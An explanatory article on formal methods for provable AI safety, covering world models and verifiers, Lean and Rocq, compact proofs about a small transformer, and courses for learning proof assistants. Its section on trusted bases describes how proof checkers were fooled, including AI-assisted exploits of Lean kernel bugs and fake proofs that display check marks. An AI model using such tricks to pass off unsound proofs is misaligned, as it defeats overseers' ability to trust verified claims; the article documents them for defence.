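# Proof assistants, type theory and formal-methods skills for provable AI safety

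## What provable-safety programmes ask of their researchers

Researchers in provable AI safety try to prove mathematically that an AI system meets a stated safety requirement. They draw on formal methods, which are techniques for describing systems in exact mathematical language and proving things about them, usually with software that checks the proof. Engineers have long used formal methods on computer chips and aircraft controllers. Applying them to AI systems is newer and requires tools that few machine learning researchers learn to use.

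Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named and defined one large family of these approaches. They start from the limits of testing. A red team (people who try to make a system misbehave) can find faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing can support statistical claims. For example, a car that drives a million miles without help from its test driver probably fails less than once in a million miles. But that estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such cars. A proof covers every situation its assumptions allow, including those nobody thought to test.

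### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee resting on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states in a formal language what the system must or must not do. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes. Evidence that a simple program can check is called a certificate.

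A water tank, long a stock example in formal methods, is enough to illustrate all of this. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes a controller that chooses the flow f into or out of a tank at least once every T seconds. In the world model, the water level x changes at rate f until the next choice and never falls below zero. The specification requires that a tank that starts within its limits stays within them. The controller may pick any flow that satisfies f ≤ (M − x)/T, where M is the maximum level.

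The proof takes one line. At any time t between 0 and T, the level is

x + f·t ≤ x + (M − x)·t/T ≤ M,

because t/T is at most 1. If the tank holds 100 cm, the level stands at 70 cm and the next choice comes in ten seconds, the controller may add at most 3 cm per second. Nothing in the argument depends on how the controller arrives at f. A thermostat could choose it, or a large neural network that nobody understands, provided that the test blocks every flow above the bound.

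The argument depends on the sensor's accuracy. If the sensor reads 70 cm when the true level is 72 cm, the same rule allows the water to reach 102 cm, so the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct. Newer versions of the example address such details. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) uses two connected tanks and includes timing, disturbances, sensor tolerances and the gap between the mathematical model and the running controller.

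Industrial controller code can fail this kind of analysis. *HyPLC* (2019) translated code from a water-treatment testbed into a form that KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software with physics, could analyse. The analysis showed that the code was unsafe because, without bounds on timing and flow rate, a pump that ran to keep the second tank from emptying could drain the first tank or overflow the second. The researchers changed the thresholds at which the controller acts, proved the new version safe and compiled it back into controller code. They also had to supply differential equations for the water, which were not in the code.

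A world model can include an estimate of its own error. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. For a controller that acts once a second for a day, n is 86,400, so if p is one in a million, the property holds with a probability of at least about 92 per cent. They also recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simple backup controller that takes over when the two differ.

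Specifications get harder to write much faster than the tank example suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them on an eight-level scale, from no specification (Level 0) to one that encodes everything humans might want (Level 7). A hand-written limit on a water level belongs at about Level 3. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is harder to specify, because the harm depends on facts about whoever follows the advice and people disagree about the borderline cases.

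Dalrymple and colleagues also address the objection that the world may be too complex to model. They answer that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, but someone still has to build the model. For household robots and medical diagnosis, two of their examples, they describe the world model in a sentence.

The paper also rates verifiers on a scale from Level 0 to Level 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. Strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. The paper acknowledges that guarantees this strong require "highly specialised cognitive labour" even for simple properties of software. Much of that labour is done in proof assistants.

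### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs that the program checks step by step. Lean, Rocq (which went by the name Coq until 2025) and Isabelle are the ones that matter most here. In Lean, a simplified tank theorem with whole-number levels and a single filling step looks like this:

```lean
theorem tank_safe (level inflow limit : Nat) (start : level ≤ limit)
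    (guard : inflow ≤ limit - level) : level + inflow ≤ limit := by
  omega
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement, which applies to any three natural numbers. Its two assumptions are that the level begins within the limit (`start`) and that the inflow does not exceed the remaining room (`guard`). The conclusion follows the statement's last colon. The third line is the proof. It uses `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers. A tactic is a command that builds part of a proof automatically.

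A tactic builds a proof term, which is an expression in Lean's core language. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type, which requires dependent types (types that mention values, such as "vector of length n"). The term for `tank_safe` is therefore a function that takes three numbers and proofs of the two assumptions, and returns a proof that the tank does not overflow. Short terms are readable. For example, `Nat.le_trans a b` combines a proof `a` that x ≤ y and a proof `b` that y ≤ z into a proof that x ≤ z. The terms that `omega` generates are much longer, and people rarely look at them.

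The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that makes the final check of every proof. It works out the type of the whole proof term and compares that type with the statement. If the two match, Lean accepts the theorem. A bug in the `omega` tactic can waste time, but it should not get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel would reject the faulty term. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, explains that a proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion when it reduces every proof to a term that a small kernel can check, however complicated the search for the proof was.

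The separation of proof search from proof checking is a large part of the attraction for AI safety. An AI system can search for a proof by any method, including one that its users neither understand nor trust, because the checker checks whether the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a basic proof checker at a few hundred lines of code.

Lean does not protect the statement in the same way. If the author deletes the assumption `start`, the theorem becomes false because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, which surprises many beginners. Since 100 − 120 is 0, a tank already at 120 with a limit of 100 passes the guard with an inflow of 0, even though it is over the limit. `omega` then fails, which alerts the author to the problem. Adding the assumption `limit < level` does more damage because it contradicts `start`. Anything then follows, and Lean accepts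 a theorem that applies to no tank.

### What a successful check leaves open

A proof assistant's check establishes that the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to support the claim made for it: the kernel, axioms, specification, compiler, hardware and model of the world.

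Lean users can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean still shows check marks on later theorems that rely on it. The command `#print axioms` exposes the gap by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. The Lean manual names three that are standard and harmless, and any other axiom needs an explanation. The manual recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that may come from a hostile source, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, confirms that it proves that exact statement, and replays it through more than one checker.

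The kernel can be wrong, and two bugs in Lean's kernel came to light in July 2026. Lean's release note of 22 July 2026 describes the first, which let a malicious program get a proof of False accepted. Every other theorem follows from False. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in arithmetic, that exploited a different bug. The developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says they issued a fix within an hour of the formal report. This second bug worked even against comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not share it, but according to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026, Kumar had also built a proof that exploited both the Lean bug and a separate bug in nanoda. Faults outside the kernel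 can mislead as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated this with a nonsense proof that displayed Lean's check marks.

These were errors in code, and the usual remedy is independent code. Lean's project slides (2026) list several kernels by different developers. The idea is that a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would catch alone. One of them is *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), a complete checker written in Lean itself. It runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original, can check all of Mathlib (Lean's main library of mathematics), and lets Carneiro prove parts of the kernel correct.

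Adding more proof checkers does not correct a bad specification. It also does not verify how a program is compiled and run. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a user who runs a program must also trust Lean's compiler, a second compiler that turns its output into machine code, and the hardware. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British government-funded research programme, Ammann expects human attention to shift towards specifications and the assumptions around them as automated proof search grows, because "the trust base concentrates into the specs" and those assumptions.

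### Four kinds of tool

Proof assistants are the most general tools in provable safety and usually the most laborious. They can check a proof of any statement that a person can express in their logic, including statements about infinitely many cases. However, an unfinished proof does not show whether the theorem is false or merely difficult. Automation helps with familiar kinds of problems. In *Hybrid Systems Verification with Isabelle/HOL* (2021), a single high-level command verifies a controller that switches a pump on and off to keep the liquid in a tank between two levels. The user still has to supply the invariant, a fact that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and finding it is often the hard part.

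A model checker does not require its user to write a proof. The user supplies a model of the system and a statement in temporal logic, a language for claims about what happens over time, such as "the tank's level never exceeds the limit". The checker tests the statement against every behaviour of the model. It either confirms the statement or returns a counterexample, which an engineer can replay as a sequence of steps leading to the overflow. Large systems can have too many states to check. One tank with 101 possible levels and a pump that is on or off has 202 states, and ten such tanks together have about 10²³. Users therefore simplify the model, but this can remove the fault they are looking for.

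SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers search for values that make a logical formula true. To prove the tank safe, an engineer asks the solver for a counterexample, which would be a level within the limit and an inflow that passes the guard but whose sum is above the limit. If the solver shows that no such numbers exist, the controller is safe. The tank in *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) has constant inflow and outflow, and its overflow condition reduces to linear inequalities over the real numbers, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The known methods for non-linear inequalities can take exponential time.

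Solvers also time out unpredictably. Rewording a formula without changing its meaning can turn a quick success into a failure. Cebeci (2025) examined 11 such unstable queries to the solver Z3 by hand and traced six to bugs in the solver. Wrong answers are rarer and more serious. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced overflow check in cvc5 could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs. Some solvers can produce a certificate that a separate program can check. Without a certificate, the entire solver is part of the trusted base.

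Neural network verifiers take a trained network, a region of inputs and a property of the outputs. Many compute bounds on what each layer can produce. If a network controls the tank, a verifier might prove that the network adds no water for any reading between 95 and 100 cm. It might also return a counterexample, run out of time, or end with bounds too loose to prove or disprove the property. Even a proof covers only the network's inputs and outputs. A network with this property could still add 1 cm per second at a reading of 94 cm, and ten seconds later the tank would overflow. Ruling out the overflow requires a larger input region, a better property and a model of the water.

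| Tool | Skill its user needs |
|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Stating a claim as a theorem, finding invariants, and breaking a proof into steps that tactics can finish |
| Model checker | Reducing a system to a manageable set of states and writing requirements in temporal logic |
| SMT solver | Encoding a question in a form that the solver handles well, and diagnosing time-outs |
| Neural network verifier | Understanding how networks compute, and choosing input regions and properties that matter in practice |

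### Why the skills rarely come together

Building a safe neural controller for even one tank could draw on most of the skills in that table, plus enough control engineering to write the equations for the water. Few people have had reason to learn all of them. Machine learning students learn to try many variants, compare averages, and treat a set of labelled examples as the definition of a right answer. They count a rise in accuracy from 97 to 98 per cent as an improvement and tolerate the remaining errors. Formal methods students learn to define correct behaviour for every possible input before they begin, and a single counterexample disproves their theorem. They get much less practice with systems like neural networks, whose designers could not say exactly what the parts are supposed to do.

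AI may change which of these skills are scarce. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues thought it possible to train AI systems to do much of the proof work at a near-expert level. By July 2026 people were using AI to find errors in Lean's kernel. But writing a proof, choosing an invariant, stating a theorem and judging whether a model fits the world are different tasks, and progress on one may not carry over to the others. For each case, from a proof about a small transformer to the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, the questions are therefore what people needed to know to do the work and which parts of it AI can now do.

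## Compact proofs about a small transformer

A compact proof is a proof about a trained model that takes far less work to check than running the model on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which combines formal proof with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights. They trained a very small transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models), studied how it solved its task, and used what they learned to prove lower bounds on its accuracy.

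### The task and the theorem

The model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head, and 8,320 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, or less than 2.5 per cent of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. A computer can try every input in a minute or two, so the team could compare each proof's accuracy bound with the true accuracy. On average the copies answered 99.92 per cent of all inputs correctly.

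Every theorem in the paper has the form

expected score ≥ b.

The score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every input is equally likely, so b is a lower bound on accuracy. The same template works for other scores and input distributions.

The proof has two parts. C is a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number. Q is a mathematical argument that C never overstates performance: for every model M′ with this architecture, C(M′) is at most the true accuracy of M′. Running C on a particular model M then gives a valid bound b = C(M). In Lean, with suitable definitions, Q would be a theorem like this:

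```lean
theorem C_sound (M : Weights) : C M ≤ accuracy M
```

Q covers every possible set of weights, so it applies to all 151 models. This also means that if the researchers misunderstand how a model works, C may return a bound too low to be useful, but it cannot return a false one unless Q itself contains a mistake.

The paper measures a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs, since Q is short by comparison. At one extreme, a program that always returns 0 does no arithmetic but gives only a trivial lower bound on accuracy. At the other, a program that runs the model on every input and counts the right answers gives the exact accuracy, and its Q takes one line because the two sides of the inequality are equal by definition. The team devised 102 strategies, most of them variations on one method that takes little computation. Four of the strategies show the pattern.

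| Proof | Operations | Average bound | Knowledge of the model behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 0.9992 | None |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 0.9531 | The model splits into three paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.702 | Larger numbers get more attention, whatever the last number is |
| Quadratic QK | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.316 | A single pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention scores |

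The proofs are named for how the compute they need grows with the number of possible values, which is 64 here. The last two need about the same compute for this tiny model, but in larger models the quadratic one needs less compute for attention than the other.

### How the trained model finds the maximum

An attention head gives each number in the sequence a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then combines what the numbers contribute into a weighted average. For a sequence t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, the model's score for a possible answer w is

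α₁·OV(t₁, w) + α₂·OV(t₂, w) + α₃·OV(t₃, w) + α₄·OV(t₄, w) + direct(t₄, w),

if we ignore small effects of position. The model outputs the answer with the highest score. The formula contains three paths through the network. The QK circuit sets the weights α. The OV circuit determines what each number contributes once it has its weight. The direct path carries the last number straight to the output without passing through the attention head.

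Each weight αᵢ is proportional to e^a(tᵢ), where a(t) is the attention score of the number t. Gross and colleagues found that a(t) rises by about 1.24 whenever t rises by 1, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. In the sequence (10, 23, 50, 49), the model puts about 77 per cent of the weight on 50 and 23 per cent on 49.

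The OV circuit copies the number the head attends to, so that number's score ends up about 22 points above the average score of the alternatives. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 inputs consist entirely of such small numbers. The direct path contributes only two or three points.

Interpretability researchers often stop at this kind of account. A proof has to deal with every "about" and "almost" in it.

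### Replacing sequences with triples

The cubic proof gets its saving from a fact about weighted averages. Consider the sequence (x, y, 50, 49), where x and y are below 50, and choose some wrong answer w. Write v(t) for the amount by which attending to t favours w over 50. Leaving position aside, the attention head's overall preference for w is

S(x, y) = [N + v(x)·e^a(x) + v(y)·e^a(y)] / [D + e^a(x) + e^a(y)],

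where N and D collect the terms for 50 and 49. Now compare S(x, y) with S(x, x) and S(y, y). Adding the numerators of S(x, x) and S(y, y) gives twice the numerator of S(x, y), and the same holds for the denominators. When we add the numerators and denominators of two fractions with positive denominators, the result always lies between the two fractions. Therefore

S(x, y) ≤ max(S(x, x), S(y, y)).

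The direct path adds the same amount on (x, x, 50, 49), (y, y, 50, 49) and (x, y, 50, 49), because it depends only on the last number, which is 49 in all three. If the model scores 50 above w on the first two sequences, it must also do so on the third. Fifty such checks can cover 2,500 sequences.

C therefore needs to consider only the maximum, the last number and one other number, which gives at most 64³ = 262,144 triples, with a few variants of each. The complete argument is longer because position has a small effect in the trained models. Gross and colleagues assume that position has the worst possible effect, and prove that the worst orderings keep equal numbers together. They also store intermediate results so that C does not recompute them. The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force.

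In *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross explains why the proof could achieve so much with so little knowledge of the model. The proof needs only the insight that the model gets its answer by attending to a single number, and it counts everything else as error. On average, the bound leaves about 787,000 inputs without a guarantee, although the models get only about 13,400 wrong.

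Compact proofs save more computation over brute force as sequences get longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on longer sequences or a larger range of numbers. For models trained to find the maximum of 20 numbers, they estimate that brute force would take 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy on average.

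### Giving up the third number

The sub-cubic proofs use less computation, so they cannot check every triple. Instead, they use the steep rise in attention to group the third numbers together. A number four below the maximum gets about 1/140 of the maximum's weight. At equal weight, a number other than the maximum can typically push a wrong answer up by as much as 43 points, but a number four below the maximum can add only about 0.3. Copying the maximum usually favours the right answer by at least 7 points. C can therefore treat all third numbers that are small enough as one case and assume the most harmful combination of their effects.

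The gap needed between the maximum and the other numbers depends on the maximum and the last number, so the researchers search separately for a suitable gap in each case. The search can take a lot of computation, but this does not add to the length of the proof because C only has to confirm that the gap works. C counts an input as a failure if another number is too close to the maximum. In the model that the paper examines most closely, about 6.9 per cent of sequences count as failures for this reason.

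C also loses accuracy by handling the paths separately. For example, suppose we want the smallest value of f(y) + g(y), where y is 0 or 1. Let f be 10 at y = 0 and 0 at y = 1, and let g be −10 at y = 0 and 0 at y = 1. The sum is always 0. If we minimise f and g separately, we get 0 + (−10) = −10. This is a valid lower bound, but it is 10 below the true minimum because the two separate minima occur at different values of y.

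The same thing happens in the model when f and g also depend on other variables, and considering all the variables together would take too much computation. Gross and colleagues' "mean+diff trick" moves the part of one function that depends mainly on y into the other function before minimising. This recovers the exact answer in the toy example and raises the average bound in the sub-cubic proof from 0.349 to 0.702, with little change in the amount of computation.

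### Why noise counts at its worst

To shorten the proof further, C would have to avoid computing the full table of attention scores. That table is the product of four matrices, and one pattern dominates it, with larger numbers getting higher scores. This pattern has a strength (singular value) of about 7,800, while the next strongest has a strength of about 13.

Once the researchers remove the leading patterns, the remainder looks like random noise and has little effect. In the most closely studied model, it changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85, while the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7. But the only simple way to find the 1.85 limit is to multiply out the matrices, which is the compute-intensive step that C is meant to avoid.

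If C uses only the separate matrices, it must allow for the worst way their small errors could combine. Random errors mostly cancel. A sum of 32 random terms, each +1 or −1, is typically about 6 in size, although it can reach 32. If C used the typical value, Q would be false, because Q covers every possible set of weights, including weights chosen so that all the errors line up.

The bound on the noise depends heavily on the choice of inequality. One standard method multiplies the Frobenius norms of the four matrices and gives a bound of 2,732. Using each matrix's largest singular value instead gives about 43 but takes more computation. The team's own method gives 5.7 if C multiplies out part of the product, and 97 if it handles every matrix separately. An error of 97 could cancel the maximum's advantage over a number 13 below it, so the average accuracy bound falls from 0.675 to 0.316 when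 C stops multiplying the matrices in the QK circuit.

### The skills behind the proofs

| Step | Skill |
|---|---|
| Finding the three paths and what each does | Interpretability: inspecting weight matrices, decomposing them into patterns, and testing a guess by removing part of the model |
| Reducing sequences to triples | Inequalities for weighted averages, and seeing which terms stay fixed |
| Grouping small numbers by their gap from the maximum | Proof design: deciding which differences to track and which to replace with a worst case |
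| Minimising over the paths separately | Exact treatment of quantifiers: keeping track of whether one value of y must serve for both terms or each term may have its own |
| Bounding the noise | Linear algebra: choosing norms and inequalities that are both cheap and tight |

Gross told Filan that he first sets a limit on the proof's computation, for example that it may grow only with the square of the number of possible values. Then he asks how much of the variation in each part of the network he can capture within that limit. The work requires interpretability to describe the model and choose which cases to group, and formal proof to check the inequalities and turn the description into a valid bound, so a specialist in only one of these fields would struggle.

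The contributions listed in the paper show a similar mixture. Gross devised the proof strategies and wrote up the formal proofs. Thomas Kwa and Euan Ong contributed substantially to the cubic proof, and Lawrence Chan's work included turning informal claims into formal theorem statements.

No proof assistant checked these theorems. Gross and colleagues present Q in their appendices as ordinary written mathematics, and they only sketch the proofs of some results, including the sub-cubic bound. C is a program in PyTorch, a machine learning library. In March 2025 Gross, who helps develop Rocq, told Filan that Q was still "on pen and paper", although a proof assistant could handle it. Q also treats the weights as exact real numbers, whereas C uses rounded arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave that difference to future work.

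The trusted base therefore includes PyTorch and dozens of pages of human-checked algebra. A single error in Q could invalidate the bounds for all 151 models. The team was led by a Rocq developer, so it clearly had the expertise to check the algebra by machine. The more likely obstacle was effort, since the paper mentions that any verification project requires a lot of work up front.

The choice of proof assistant would also affect what "compact" means. The paper needs a system in which the time to check a proof grows in proportion to its length, and suggests the logic behind Isabelle. In systems with dependent types, such as Lean and Rocq, the kernel can need a long computation to check a short proof term, so the researchers would have to count the steps of the check instead of the symbols in the proof.

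### Modular addition, groups and language models

The model in the founding paper lacks the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) found in ordinary transformers. These layers apply a non-linear function to their inputs, so a researcher cannot simply multiply the matrices on either side of it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The researchers found that the MLP approximates an integral whose exact value gives the right answer. Each neuron computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and the sum of these areas approximates the integral.

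This turns part of the proof into the familiar problem of bounding the error of a numerical approximation. The team aimed for an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the number of parameters in that part of the network. However, Gross told Filan that the bounds were "kind of bad". The trained network's overestimates and underestimates largely cancel, but the researchers do not know why, so the proof cannot use the cancellation. The noise in the attention scores poses much the same difficulty.

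Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross extended the approach to networks that learn group operations, a family that includes addition on a clock and the composition of rotations and reflections. They first described an idealised set of weights and used symmetry to prove that a network with those weights answers correctly by some margin. Then they bounded the difference between the ideal weights and the trained ones. According to Gross, nearly all the computation goes into the second step. He also said that the matrix inequalities from the maximum task carried over unchanged to modular addition and groups, which suggests that researchers can reuse at least the tedious part of the work.

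The second step separates compact proofs from much other mathematical work on small networks. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), for example, constructs idealised networks for modular addition and proves that they almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons goes to infinity. That result helps explain how such an algorithm could work, but it does not bound the accuracy of any particular trained network.

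Others have taken up compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a test for any mechanistic explanation, however it was found, in which a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. Gross also came to emphasize this use because proofs about large models were so hard to obtain.

The founding paper offers moderate support for the idea. Among proofs of similar length that treat the attention scores as a single pattern, bounds tend to be tighter for models in which that pattern is more dominant. For the group of strategies with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds. When all the strategies are compared together, more understanding seems to go with worse bounds, but that is because the researchers used their understanding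 to shorten the proofs.

By March 2025 Gross was advising a project that used crosscoders to study language models. Crosscoders are auxiliary networks that describe a model's activity across all its layers as a combination of a few features. The project planned to check how pairs of features interact instead of running the model on every text. Gross thought the accuracy bounds would almost certainly be worthless, but hoped to learn which interactions the crosscoder had missed.

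### Whether the method can leave toy scale

The results on noise suggest a serious objection, which is that the method may not scale to larger models. The model has one layer, no MLP and a one-line task, and its researchers understand it unusually well. Even so, handling four matrices separately increases the estimate of the noise from 1.85 to 97. Larger models have many more matrices, with non-linear functions between them. If errors compound at every step, the bounds could fall to zero long before the method reaches a useful system.

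Gross and colleagues reply that they do not claim to have solved the problem of scale, and that difficulties with proofs reflect difficulties in understanding networks, so better interpretability should lead to better bounds. But they suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up. If they are right, even a perfect account of a model's algorithm would leave the noise unexplained, and better interpretability of the usual kind would not be enough.

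Gross's more practical answer to Filan was to change the network. Developers could train a model further to suppress noise that does nothing useful. Where noise is a by-product of useful work elsewhere in the network, they could replace random structure with systematic structure. For example, random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this requires checking every pair. If developers choose the directions by a rule, a short proof can cover them all. Gross saw no fundamental obstacle to proofs about high-stakes models that developers are willing to alter in this way, though he expected them to be very difficult. He did not expect useful compact proofs about deployed models that nobody has trained to be interpretable.

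A third option is to weaken the guarantee. The founding paper suggests replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, and Gross was also interested in sampling entries of the matrices instead of computing them all. Both could make the bounds much tighter, but they would give up some protection against rare or deliberately constructed failures.

Filan also objected that a bound on average performance does little to rule out a rare catastrophe. Gross answered that the proofs already divide inputs into cases, so researchers can give dangerous cases more weight or require no failures at all, although the bounds may get much worse. Researchers would still have to specify what counts as a failure. For a language model that must never give bomb-making instructions, Gross suggested using a second model to check whether each output is dangerous. He did not regard this check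 as a definition of safety, but hoped that a short enough proof would show people why the outputs pass.

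## The Software Foundations course and other ways to learn a proof assistant

Gross was already a Rocq developer when he began working on compact proofs. Most machine learning researchers would have to learn Rocq from scratch, and the usual starting point has long been *Software Foundations*, a free textbook series that Benjamin Pierce began at the University of Pennsylvania.

Each chapter is a Rocq file. Readers open it in an editor, step through the examples and fill in the missing proofs, and Rocq checks their work as they go. Each exercise has a rating of one to five stars. According to Software Foundations' *Preface*, a one-star exercise should take a minute or two, a three-star exercise ten minutes to half an hour, and the hardest ones longer.

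### What the first volume teaches

In the first volume, *Logical Foundations*, readers begin by defining the days of the week, Booleans and the natural numbers for themselves, and proving equations that Rocq can confirm by simplifying both sides. They then learn about induction, lists, and functions that work on any type or take other functions as inputs. After that they learn more tactics and how to prove statements that contain "and", "or", "not" or "there exists". They also learn to define properties by rules, for example that 0 is even and that n + 2 is even whenever n is. One long exercise at this stage is to verify a regular-expression matcher.

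Later chapters explain that proofs are programs, as with Lean's proof terms. Readers then learn Imp, a small programming language with assignments and loops, and prove properties of programs written in it. The last chapters, on extraction and automation, show how to turn Rocq functions into OCaml programs and shorten routine proofs.

Induction is likely to be the biggest change for a machine learning researcher, and much of the difficulty lies in choosing what to prove. Take a loop that adds up a list of whole numbers and keeps a running total a:

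total(a, []) = a

total(a, x :: rest) = total(a + x, rest)

Here [] is the empty list, and x :: rest is a list whose first element is x. An exercise might ask for a proof that the loop gives the right sum if it starts at 0:

```coq
Theorem total_sum : forall l, total 0 l = sum l.
Proof.
  (* fill in here *)
Admitted.
```

`Admitted` makes Rocq accept the theorem without a proof, much like `sorry` in Lean. To replace it, the learner proves the claim for the empty list, then assumes it for `rest` and tries to prove it for `x :: rest`. After some simplification, Rocq displays the goal `total x rest = x + sum rest`. The learner is stuck because the assumption only covers totals that start at 0, and this one starts at `x`.

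The way out is to prove something stronger, namely that total(a, l) = a + sum(l) for every a. The assumption now covers every starting value, including a + x, and what remains is

(a + x) + sum(rest) = a + (x + sum(rest)),

which is simple arithmetic. Software Foundations' *Logical Foundations* has a section on this technique, under the heading "Varying the Induction Hypothesis".

Machine learning researchers already know how to program and debug with fast feedback, and both skills carry over well. After each step, the proof assistant displays the remaining goals and the facts available to prove them, which is more precise feedback than a loss curve. But it takes practice to read these goals, to split off part of a proof as a separate lemma, and to search a library for a lemma whose name one doesn't know. Linear algebra helps little at first, because the first volume of Software Foundations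 deals with numbers, lists and small programs.

A course can cover most of the volume in a semester. Ringer's (2026) *Software Foundations* course at the University of Illinois schedules 12 chapters between late August and early December. The book assumes no particular background beyond some mathematical maturity, but the University of Pennsylvania expects students in its version of the course, CIS 5000, to have significant programming experience and to have taken a course in programming languages or compilers. It also warns that the homework gets much harder as the course goes on.

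### Later volumes and the Lean edition

The second volume covers the theory of programming languages, including Hoare logic, a method for proving that if one condition holds before a program runs, another holds afterwards. Other volumes cover verified data structures, random testing against a specification, C programs, and separation logic, which helps in reasoning about programs that change data in memory. Pierce (2026) announced a seventh volume, on security, in *New Software Foundations release for Rocq 9*.

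Lean had nothing quite like this. In *Working on a Translation of Software Foundations to LEAN*, Mishra (2025) complained that Lean's books made learners switch between a web page or PDF and their editor. Shreyas Srinivas, who had worked through some early chapters in Lean, replied that a translation would need substantial revision because supposedly equivalent tactics behave differently. For example, the Rocq book spends a lot of time on `inversion`, a tactic for working out how a fact could have arisen, but Lean's `cases` handles this easily.

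In late August 2026, the Lean edition was ready only for volunteer testers. According to the project's current README, *Software Foundations in Lean* has two complete volumes, *Logical Foundations* and *Hoare Logic*. The third, *Type Systems*, is a draft that the team expects to tidy up by the end of 2026. Penn's CIS 5000 hosts the browsable version. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* is a separate project, in which AI translated the first volume's statements from Rocq to Lean.

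### Other routes

| Route | What it teaches | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Number Game | Proofs about addition and multiplication, as levels of a browser game | Anyone who wants to try Lean before installing it |
| *The Mechanics of Proof* | Elementary proofs, first in English and then in Lean | People who have written few proofs |
| *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* | Logic, tactics and dependent types | People who want to understand how Lean works |
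| *Mathematics in Lean* | Formalising mathematics with Mathlib | People with a mathematical background |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Logical Verification* | Lean, functional programming and the meaning of programs | Computer scientists who prefer Lean to Rocq |
| *Concrete Semantics* | Isabelle and the meaning of programs | Computer scientists who want to use Isabelle |

In *Software verification tutorials?*, Ypres (2023) describes the *Hitchhiker's Guide* as heavily inspired by *Concrete Semantics*. Ypres considers *Software Foundations* more practical than the textbook that *Concrete Semantics* draws on. Brown University's course *Formal Proof and Verification* (2025) covers most of the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, along with theorems from pure mathematics.

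None of these books is specifically for AI safety researchers. A spring course on formal methods at the University of Illinois (2026) came closer, as it covered both classical software and systems that contain machine learning models. There is also little evidence on which proof assistant is easiest to learn. In *Proof Assistants for Teaching*, Tran Minh, Gonnord and Narboux (2025) knew of no systematic comparison that favoured any one for teaching, so it makes more sense to choose by subject.

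### Studies of beginners

Most studies of beginners test whether proof assistants help students write proofs on paper. *Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bottoni, Cattaneo and Saçıkara, 2025) describes a semester in which first-year volunteers at the University of Zurich learned Lean over eleven sessions. The researchers interviewed five of these students and four who had not used Lean, and compared their proofs. The Lean group did slightly better, but the researchers considered the sample too small to settle the question. As volunteers, the Lean students may also have been keener to begin with.

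*Waterproof* (2022) cites two more small studies. Thoma and Iannone found that students who attended a Lean workshop wrote better proofs by hand than students who had not used Lean. Knobelsdorf and colleagues found that students on a small Rocq course did worse on paper than in Rocq. Both results could be right, since using a proof assistant could improve a student's work on paper even if the student still depends on its feedback.

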